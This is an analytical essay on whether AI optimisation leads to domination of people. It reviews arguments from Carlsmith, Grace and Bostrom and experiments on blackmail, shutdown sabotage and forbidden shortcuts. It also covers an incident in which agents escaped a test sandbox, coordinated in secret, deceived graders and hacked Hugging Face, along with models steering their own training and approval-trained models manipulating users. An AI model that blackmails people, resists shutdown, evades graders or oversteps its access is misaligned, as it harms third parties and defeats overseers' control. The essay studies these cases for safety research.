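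Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. In their example, a network learns to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits by training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A rule that gets all 992 right could still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the remaining pairs, so the number of such rules has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these rules are useless outside the training examples, yet real networks do learn to add.

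Carlsmith replied with an example in which Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, Carlsmith would give a high probability to Chinese. Suppose Carlsmith then learned that Bob had recently played golf, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have misled him about the golf, but he doesn't think this should change his guess about the restaurant much. If there is evidence that training disfavours schemers, he would rather examine it directly. He also pointed out that some arguments for scheming don't rely on counting. For example, a model might pick up an unintended goal early on and later realise that behaving well would protect that goal.

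Carlsmith is right that one failed count doesn't refute every other. But goals, unlike restaurants, don't come in natural units. Thorstad used Dreamland to raise this problem, since dividing one state into many changed the result. Turner suggests that a better argument would be based on how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, which nobody knows how to measure. Belrose and Pope therefore give a good reason to ignore a bare count, but their addition example is not much evidence that trained systems will be safe, because a network that generalises well could also carry a bad goal reliably into new situations.

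### How goal-directed a useful system has to be

The counting argument assumes that the system has some goal it pursues consistently. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether useful systems need one. She imagines a range of machines that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A thermostat is at one end, a system that also opens the windows is further along, and a system at the far end funds research, influences the culture and builds a vast mining empire, all to keep the room at that temperature. Only machines near the far end take every worthwhile opportunity to advance their goal. Grace calls machines well short of that end "weak pseudo-agents". A robot could tidy a house with a huge set of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", without tending to look for new ways to make houses tidy.

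She also doubts that market demand will produce systems that pursue one goal at any cost. If strong optimisers tend to ruin whatever their users forgot to mention, users have a reason to buy weaker ones. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She accepts that some of the harm will fall on people other than the buyers, so buyers will probably choose more goal-directed systems than would be best for society.

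In 2022 she sketched a future in which most demand goes to systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Developers have since put a great deal of work into agents that carry out long tasks, so that version of her objection looks weaker. Her main point still holds, because an agent can work for hours on a piece of software without treating the rest of the world as material for it. In another of her scenarios, an AI tries to make Walmart profitable by forecasting the market and planning strategy, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour.

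A year earlier, Grace (2021) had argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is nonetheless some pressure towards the far end. Grace was answering Shah's objection to arguments like Omohundro's. Shah had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground is perfectly consistent if it values exactly that series of twitches. So maximising expected utility doesn't imply that an agent will gather resources or do anything else alarming.

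Grace replied that an agent's actual preferences matter, not the ones an observer could invent for it. In her example, an assistant offers to buy its owner a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, then takes a dollar off by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 for a membership whose morning classes are never available. If the assistant really wants a good membership and a low bill, it has a reason to change how it weighs them, even though someone could invent a strange preference that makes its choices sensible. Its makers have the same reason, and more consistent rivals may outcompete it. Since inconsistent agents partly undo their own work, she expects these changes to make agents more goal-directed on average.

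The argument gives a reason to expect systems to become more coherent, but no estimate of how fast. Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Attempts to fix inconsistent preferences can also fail. In the later essay, Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it starts valuing oranges the same as pears, its preferences still go round in a circle. The pressure towards coherence may not apply at all to a system made only of reflexes, because it has no preferences to reconcile. Coherence therefore gives some support to step 4, but not enough to show that systems will reach the far end of her range before people notice and respond.

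### Understanding a request and caring about it

A system can be strongly goal-directed and harmless if its goal is to do what people mean. Thorstad cites GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumours as evidence that language models already understand what people mean. He contrasts this with two simpler systems. One learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests. The other learned to chop trees as fast as possible in a well-wooded environment, then caused deforestation in new ones. When he suggested the key-collecting strategy to GPT-4o, it rejected it because the game gave points for opening chests. He expects more capable systems with broader training to make fewer such mistakes, much as people do.

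Bostrom had already given the standard reply in *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI that has the final goal of making people happy and pursues it by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The AI may understand that its programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would therefore follow their intentions only when doing so served its goal. For example, it might behave as they intended while they could still switch it off.

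GPT-4o's refusal is compatible with both views. A model that cared about people would refuse, and so would one that had merely learned which answers people approve of. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary what a model gains by acting on its understanding of what people want, while keeping that understanding fixed. They could ask a model whether a user would want code that only passes the visible tests, then give it a programming task that it cannot solve honestly, with no sign that anyone will check. If it answered "no" 98 times out of 100 but cheated on 30 out of 100 tasks, misunderstanding could not plausibly explain most of the cheating.

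Vaid's experiments come close to this, because the instructions forbade the cheat, so the agents did not need to work out what people wanted. But the agents readily copied their teammates, which suggests that they were weakly committed to the rule rather than strongly committed to some other goal. Unlike an honest agent or a conformist one, Bostrom's AI would follow the rule whenever breaking it was risky and break it whenever that served its goal.

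A model that recognises a test could behave well only because it is being tested. Evidence from inside the network could help researchers tell whether this is the case. If they identified the activity that represents what a user meant, changed it, and found that the model's actions changed along with its explanations, they would know that the model uses this information to decide what to do as well as to explain itself. They would still have to find out whether it does so when it could gain a lot by ignoring the user.

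### Whether alien motives would be enough

*The Problem*, published in August 2025, argues that a superintelligence is very likely to be strongly goal-directed, because solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A system that can run a long project has to notice obstacles and find ways round them. The paper also argues that training lets developers select how a system behaves but not the reasoning that produces the behaviour. On this view, an assistant may be helpful for reasons that would make it behave quite differently if it became much more powerful.

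Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A critical essay, *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, summarises their thesis: AI trained with anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and once it is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection gave humans a taste for sugar because sweet foods helped their ancestors survive, but humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.

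Turner uses the same analogy to reach a much less alarming conclusion. He agrees that a learning process need not produce a mind that wants what the process selected for, and infers that AI systems need not want reward. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that nobody can predict what such systems will want, and that few of the possibilities leave room for people. Their inference needs more support than the analogy provides, because unintended preferences can be harmless. Another objection, in the critical essay, is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a theory that data could refute.

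Grace gives a reason to expect smaller errors. Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that leaving one thing, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could produce a worthless future. Grace compares such an omission to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. Networks that learn from photographs rarely produce faces without noses, so a system that learns values from a lot of data might not leave out boredom either. She makes a major exception for a system that understood its situation, because it could pretend to have the values its trainers wanted, and its real values could then be almost anything.

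Carlsmith replied in November 2025 that even alien motives need not be disastrous, because a system that has them can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. A guide dog stops at a kerb without sharing its owner's reasons for stopping. Developers would only need the system to refuse to seize power in the situations it actually meets, which is much less than a perfect copy of human values.

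One of those situations might be a real opportunity to take control, which developers cannot safely create as a test. They would have to infer what the system would do from how it behaves when less is at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that inference to fail at the first real opportunity, when nobody would get a second try. Carlsmith thinks the central issue is how well good behaviour generalises, which alien motives alone don't determine. His position is easier to support with evidence because researchers can test generalisation across many smaller temptations, but these tests can't fully reproduce a real opportunity to take control.

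In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticises pessimists for treating a vague argument about incentives, with many hidden assumptions, as proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day greatly underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. He rejects one such assumption, that a model must pursue a single, narrow goal in a clean and calculating way. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex, with many human-like motivations and personas picked up from their training text.

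Amodei's criticism works best against people who claim that catastrophe is inevitable, and has less force against Carlsmith, whose estimates fell far short of certainty. Experience with today's models is also limited evidence about far more capable ones. Amodei does think the danger is real. He suggests that a model might turn against people because it has read so many stories about AI rebellions, or because it takes a moral idea to an extreme. Such a model could still try to dominate people, but not because it was pursuing one goal by the most efficient route.

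### How consistent current models are

Amodei's complaint is partly a matter for measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' mistakes look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like random error. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always says 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

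Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. On every task and frontier model they measured, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When they split the attempts at the same science question at the median length, the longer half was substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the rise was not just because harder questions take longer. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

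Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

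A model can become less erratic overall even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If bias² falls from 80 to 10 while variance falls from 20 to 15, error-incoherence rises from 20 to 60 per cent. Developers can also reduce variance by averaging answers. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, using 320 answers per question, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. For a model whose error was half bias and half variance, averaging 32 answers would cut error-incoherence from 50 to about 3 per cent. Averaging is much harder with actions in the world, because an agent usually can't go back and try again.

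Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. Their results count against the picture of present models as relentless optimisers, but are weaker evidence about goals than that conclusion suggests. A system can fail inconsistently while pursuing a consistent goal, just as a poor chess player loses in a different way each time but still wants to win every game. Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, so they were not designed to reveal a hidden aim. All the commercial models tested date from the first half of 2025.

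Hägele and colleagues also believe that the objectives in their tasks closely matched what people wanted. Where an objective differs from what people want, the bias includes that gap, and a more capable model would not close it by pursuing the objective more accurately. They worry that this gap would make up most of the remaining error as other errors disappear, so they think their findings make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

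## Experiments and incidents in which AI systems threatened people or resisted being stopped

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Few of the tasks that Hägele and colleagues set gave a model anything to gain by threatening a person, but a test that Anthropic built in 2025 did. Its researchers gave Claude Opus 4 emails from a fictional company, which implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic reported that in such scenarios the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair. Anthropic then published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models, and emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own models.

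In the wider study, models controlled an email account at a simulated company. The pressure on them could come from a threat to their assigned goal or to their continued operation. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models chose harmful actions when the pressure was strong enough. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that the results included extortion, leaks of information and refusals, and that the models' behaviour also depended on whether they took the situation to be a test.

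Blackmail is coercion in the strict sense, so this study is more relevant to domination than any experiment on cheating. But the researchers built step 2 into the set-up by putting an engineer in the model's way and supplying emails it could use to pressure the engineer. The test measures step 3, whether anything else the model values holds it back, and often nothing did.

An inbox that contains both a plan to replace the model and a secret about the person carrying out the plan resembles the opening of a thriller, so a model trained on many thrillers may simply be continuing the story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that role-play tests in general can't separate a model's own tendencies from its role-playing. They cite a 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues that used more realistic scenarios and found low rates of scheming, which rose sharply when the prompt included phrases encouraging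 the model to act on its own initiative.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a simpler test in which a model worked through a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut down the machine. Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when it had been instructed beforehand to comply if such a message appeared. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted less often.

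Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 attempts under each set of instructions. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it requested the next problem at once, so attempts in which it first tried to hand in its answers counted as failures. This is a stricter standard than Palisade's.

| Situation | Complied at once |
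|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say a shutdown message may come, and to comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The two sets of clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in any of more than 500 samples. When Gemini did resist, its written reasoning was about finishing the maths or not losing its answers. In a third of its failures to comply under the original instructions, the reasoning included speculation that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but 89 per cent of them included the same speculation. The DeepMind team concluded that the experiment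 is better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of models pursuing their own agenda.

A system that complies in all 1,000 attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. Compliance also depends on how the instruction is worded, so anyone relying on a prompt to keep an agent stoppable would have to word it well. Palisade still saw some resistance in its own follow-up with clearer instructions, and the DeepMind team confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs.

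One reader objected in the comments that the team had explained away the interesting part, since a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is reasoning exactly as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. On this view, the result with the clear instruction shows only that present models give more weight to instructions than to that reasoning, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful means. A member of the team replied by distinguishing a narrow tendency to avoid shutdown when it would prevent a particular task from a general tendency to preserve oneself whatever the task. The experiment fits the narrow tendency but gives no evidence for the general one.

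The results count against the idea that the systems value survival as an end in itself, since the threat of being wiped did not change their behaviour. They count much less against the incentive Clark describes. In his formula, an agent that has already finished its task loses nothing from an intervention, so he would also expect perfect compliance after the task. But the full argument needs the incentive to outweigh whatever competes with it, and in these tests one clear instruction was enough to override it.

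### Tests for instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by He and colleagues, examined whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark has 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another model judges whether each response contains reasoning of that kind.

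Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow a model through its training. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers had released copies saved along the way. After learning to imitate example answers, the model gave instrumental responses to 19 of the 76 scenarios. After training on preferences between answers, it gave 29. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the number rose to 35 early on, then fell to 9 by the end. The share of instrumental responses from a 32-billion-parameter version also fell between the first stage and the last, from 36 to 22 per cent.

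Between the first and last stages of the smaller model, 13 scenarios changed from instrumental to non-instrumental, and 3 changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen about one time in 50, so the fall is probably real. The peak is less certain, because two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of responses at that stage, compared with 88 per cent at the last. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a model that had learned to reason at greater length might be stopped before proposing anything, which would lower its score.

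The study is evidence against the simple idea that more optimisation steadily produces more power-seeking. It provides little evidence about training on tasks where controlling people would increase the reward, because its rewards came from tasks like maths and coding.

*Instrumental Choices* measures what agents do when they have working tools and an ordinary job, rather than what a model writes. In one of its seven tasks, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is short. The agent can reduce the service's usage and ask for more money, or it can take a shortcut by using another team's credits without the required approval. Other tasks offer a chance to tamper with maintenance or shutdown controls. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models eight versions of each task, three times each, and found shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1 per cent.

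| Version of the tasks | Shortcuts in 210 attempts |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, critical and with existential stakes | 3 |
| Rules vague, official route open | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

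The overall rate combines quite different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules allowed the shortcut, so the agent was not defying anyone. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 attempts, or 2 per cent. Blocking the official route raised that to 18 per cent.

The same incentive affected some models far more than others. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. When the official route was blocked and the budget was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. A follow-up tested the Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. With the official route blocked, they took a forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. Either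 a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being stuck reduced that to 4.

Most of the agents that took a shortcut had tried the official route first, and most had opened a document containing the rule they broke. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and no task required an agent to threaten anyone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

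A similar pattern appeared outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products so that the tests would show what the models could do. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model got out of their isolated environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

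In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark and said they had broken into another company to get the solutions. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives a different motive. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They believed that the scorer would also read their records to check that they had solved the tasks properly, so they set out to learn how it worked and deceive it. Hundreds of agents attacked the other company largely to get round this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

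OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 joined the attack. Some ran experiments to get information for the group, even though doing so could have made them fail their own tasks. METR's account is incomplete because its data lacked a small share of the activity and it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

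Impossible tasks were a major factor. In its technical report, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An agent could also be more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed it more reasoning.

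The attack fits poorly with Hägele and colleagues' comparison to industrial accidents, because hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same unintended end. It is better evidence for step 1 than any laboratory result, because the score left out other people's property and the agents disregarded it. It also supports part of step 2, because access to more computers helped the agents. The evidence for control over people is much weaker. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the automated graders but few signs that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

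Defenders of the argument saw it as a warning. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, stress that the agents coordinated to gain resources, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the group. They also mention a similar incident at Anthropic in which agents deceived people instead of hacking a company, which is closer to what step 2 requires. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has described how a group of rogue agents might come to run an AI company and the development of later systems. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the agents could seize power by force.

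Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, was less impressed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it", he says in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, adding that the agent's way out was to cheat. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who sees the incident as a rebellion, but the optimisation argument doesn't depend on rebellion. Wiener was worried in 1960 about a system that does serious damage while pursuing the task it was set.

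In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) disputes the step from such incidents to Cotra's scenario. He takes the incidents seriously but thinks that seizing military power is much harder than people in AI safety suggest. The attack can't show whether he is right. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, which supports his view, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and METR found that the agents' activity had died down after many of their runs reached their end.

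### Calculation, stories or habit

An agent that takes a shortcut as a calculated means to an end should take it only when it is useful. *Instrumental Choices* found roughly this pattern. With permission held fixed, agents took the useful shortcut 17 times and the useless one once. The same explanation fits the Hugging Face agents' concentration on tasks they couldn't solve. In each case the agents' end was the task at hand, and nothing suggests they had a goal that lasted beyond it.

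Dramatic details made almost no difference to the models' behaviour, which suggests that they weren't mainly acting out stories about rebellious machines. Critical and existential stakes did not change the number of shortcuts, and Gemini still complied when it learned that it would be wiped. But these tests used office jobs and maths problems, which had little plot. Imitation remains a good candidate explanation for the blackmail, because Anthropic's emails gave the model a motive and material for a threat, as a story might give a villain.

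Another possibility is that models misbehave because they think the situation isn't real. Gemini's remarks about a hidden puzzle support this for the shutdown test. But in *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts contained a clear sign that the agent suspected a test, and the agent took the shortcut in just one of those. Even if this explanation is right, an agent could do real harm by misjudging where a test ends. The Hugging Face agents knew they were taking a test, but the company they attacked was real.

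The best evidence that the models acted out of habit comes from OpenAI's review of its own training runs. Cheating had become more common over the runs that produced the models involved in the attack. In one case, an agent meant to recreate a software library obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. The research model had also learned to probe its surroundings when its usual tools failed and, in rare cases, to improvise ways of contacting other agents. When OpenAI later gave models the instructions and software that surround them in its products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the benchmark could fall more than a hundredfold. Such a large drop from a change in setup would be surprising if the attacks came from a fixed drive for power.

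The explanations based on habit and calculation can both be right, because training might reinforce a general habit of looking for any way to get a high score, while the agent would still have to work out which way to use. This would explain why usefulness matters so much within a model while models with different training behave so differently. The problem would also seem more tractable than an inevitable drive, provided developers notice which habits they are rewarding, though OpenAI found these habits only after the attack.

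In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) objects to applying the convergence thesis to the Hugging Face attack because the thesis may be defined too vaguely to have predicted anything. This is a fair objection to explanations given after the event, when almost anything an agent acquires can count as a resource. It is weaker against an experiment that varies whether a shortcut is useful and records what the system does.

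The newest models' motives are even harder to interpret. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, by the pseudonymous N8 Programs (2026), collects cases in which models appear to scheme for good reasons. Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes gave answers it knew were wrong but expected a faulty answer key to reward, and sometimes tried to steer its training to preserve its values. The Chinese model GLM-5.3, by contrast, reasoned that training must not reinforce a pattern of resisting shutdown. Preserving one's goals is on Bostrom's list, and a kind motive doesn't remove the problem of domination. If a system decides for itself which corrections to accept, the people responsible for it lose some control over it, even if its values are excellent.

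In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) argue that the idea of AI systems turning against people contradicts itself. It requires an intelligence general enough to overpower humanity but unable to recognise when carrying out a command literally has become absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would step back and question the command. Language models can't do this, in their view, because the models are "plot extenders", which continue a story from within and never experience it as incoherent. On this account, the blackmail and the Hugging Face attack show the limits of the models' generality.

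There is no contradiction if, as Bostrom held, recognising that a plan is absurd and caring about it are separate abilities. METR's findings favour this view, since they describe agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Archer and Suhendra could answer, perhaps rightly, that noticing a limit is not the same as questioning the plan. But then their notion of general intelligence includes a kind of responsibility that a system might not need in order to do great harm. They accept that the systems are risky, and the kind of intelligence involved would matter little to someone being blackmailed by a plot extender that can send email.

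### Power-seeking that cannot succeed

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very good at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether it was worth doing. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) raises a general concern based on this combination. In the usual scenarios, an AI tries to take power only if it has a plausible chance of success.

Brad Taylor thinks a model might try to gain power even when it has no plausible chance of succeeding. It could come to want power for its own sake, either through reinforcement learning or from a character it picked up in training. Training also makes models best at tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, and leaves them worse at judging whether a particular action helps a larger plan. Such a model could carry out one dangerous step after another in a plan that would almost certainly fail.

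Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of taking control of a country but a one-in-five chance of disabling its power grid in the attempt. A rational agent with anything to lose would not try. A misguided one might, and the blackout would be just as bad for the people living through it. Taylor concludes that this danger arrives earlier than the danger from rational power-seeking, because it doesn't require a system that could win. He illustrates the possibility with three scenarios, but these can't show how likely it is. The Hugging Face agents provide only partial support, since their aim was a passing score, not power.

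If Taylor is right, step 5 matters less for safety than for the argument. A failed takeover attempt would not subordinate anyone for long, so it would not make the optimisation-as-domination argument true. But it would weaken the reassurance that Walsh and others draw from the difficulty of taking over the world. Steckler shares their doubts about takeover, but thinks poorly controlled AI could do large-scale damage without it, above all in military use.

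## When people's own preferences and behaviour become what is optimised

In the tests and incidents above, people mattered mainly because they could stop the system or lower its score. Many commercial systems depend on people more directly, because people's reactions are the score. A social media feed earns reward when its users click, and developers often train chatbots on which answers users approve of. Such a system can score higher by finding things people already like, or by changing people until they like whatever it can easily supply.

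This makes step 2 of the argument easier to defend. Omohundro's chess robot gains from influencing people only if they might interrupt its game, whereas a system rewarded for approval gains from any influence that raises approval. That influence is also more likely to be manipulation than coercion. Coercion penalises people for acting on their wishes but doesn't change those wishes, so a tenant under threat still wants the hallway door open. Manipulation changes what people believe or want by bypassing their judgement. If it works, they may be pleased with the result and see nothing to complain about.

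### A person whose preferences can change

Most methods for training AI on human preferences treat those preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It adds a variable θ, for the person's "cognitive state", to the Markov decision process, the model of step-by-step choice that Turner and his colleagues used. The cognitive state covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges events.

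At each step the world is in a state *s*, the person is in a state θ, and the system takes an action *a*. Together these determine the probabilities of the world's next state, *s*′, and the person's next state. The reward for the step is *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′). Because the reward depends on θ, the same event can be worth 9 to a person in one state and 1 in another.

Suppose a feed earns 6 points a day by serving a user's tastes, or 60 over ten days. It could instead spend three days on material that earns only 2 a day but makes the user easier to please, then earn 9 a day for the other seven days, for a total of 69. By the user's original tastes, those seven days are worth only 1 point each, so the whole plan is worth 13. Suppose also that the changed user would rate the old feed at only 3 a day and the first three days of the new plan still at 2 each.

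| Plan | What the feed earns | Value by original tastes | Value by changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the user's tastes | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Change the user first | 69 | 13 | 69 |

The original user prefers the first plan by a wide margin, but the changed user prefers the second. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In their example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one 100. The total reward is therefore zero after the second exposure and positive from the third.

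### Whose preferences count

A designer who wants a feed to serve its user's wishes has to decide which version of the user to serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide. One is to score each day by the user's tastes on that day. Under this rule, changing the user scores 69 and not changing them scores 60, so the feed changes the user. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning in effect follow this rule, because a click reflects the user's tastes at that moment.

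Using the tastes the user ends up with gives the same result in this example. In general, it rewards manipulation even more, because it ignores the user's earlier tastes. Standard training on human feedback resembles this, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Using the original tastes would protect this user, by a score of 60 to 13. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. Serving people's original tastes can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though he rates every further step at −10.

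The designer could instead optimise for the tastes the user would have developed without the system, or forbid the system from changing how those tastes develop. Neither option allows a tutor to improve anyone's taste beyond what would have happened anyway. The designer could also declare one set of tastes correct, but somebody would have to choose that set.

The most cautious of the eight rules accepts a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes the person could come to have. From the plans that pass, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making another worse off. Whether the manipulative plan passes depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means the ordinary feed, the plan fails, because the original user loses 47 points. If it means no feed at all, worth 0 to everyone, the plan passes, because it is worth 13 to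 the original user and 69 to the changed one. Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline is hard to define in practice, but they worry more that the rule will often permit only inaction.

They found examples where each of the eight objectives either leads to bad influence or makes the AI too risk-averse to be useful, and they suspect that no objective is right in every case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

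### How far ahead the system plans

The feed in the example gains from changing its user only if it plans far enough ahead. Over seven days, it earns 42 points whether or not it changes the user. Over eight days, it earns 51 points if it changes the user and 48 if it doesn't. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible states and a system whose actions have deterministic results. If the change cannot be undone, and the average reward afterwards can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

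This seems to be a reason to prefer systems that plan only a step or two ahead, but those systems favour clickbait. Clickbait gets a click immediately and reduces the user's trust in the feed later. A system that optimises only for the next click always chooses it, while one that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

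Users can also leave, and a system that plans ahead would have to allow for that. Suppose a share *q* of users give up on the feed after the three dull days. Changing users then earns 6 + 63(1 − *q*) points on average, which is more than 60 if *q* is below one in seven. So the threat of leaving protects people if enough of them would leave. It protects them less if the change makes them more attached to the feed.

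Another safeguard is to predict changes in users' preferences before releasing the system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to estimate the shifts a recommender would cause, and to penalise it in training for those outside a range the designers consider safe. In simulations, systems with the penalty stayed significantly closer to that range. The method relies on a model of how preferences produce choices, which nobody can check directly because preferences are not observable.

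### Models trained to win approval

Williams and Carroll, whose models learned to single out vulnerable users, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. They retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that simulated users. The conversations covered therapy-style talk, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views.

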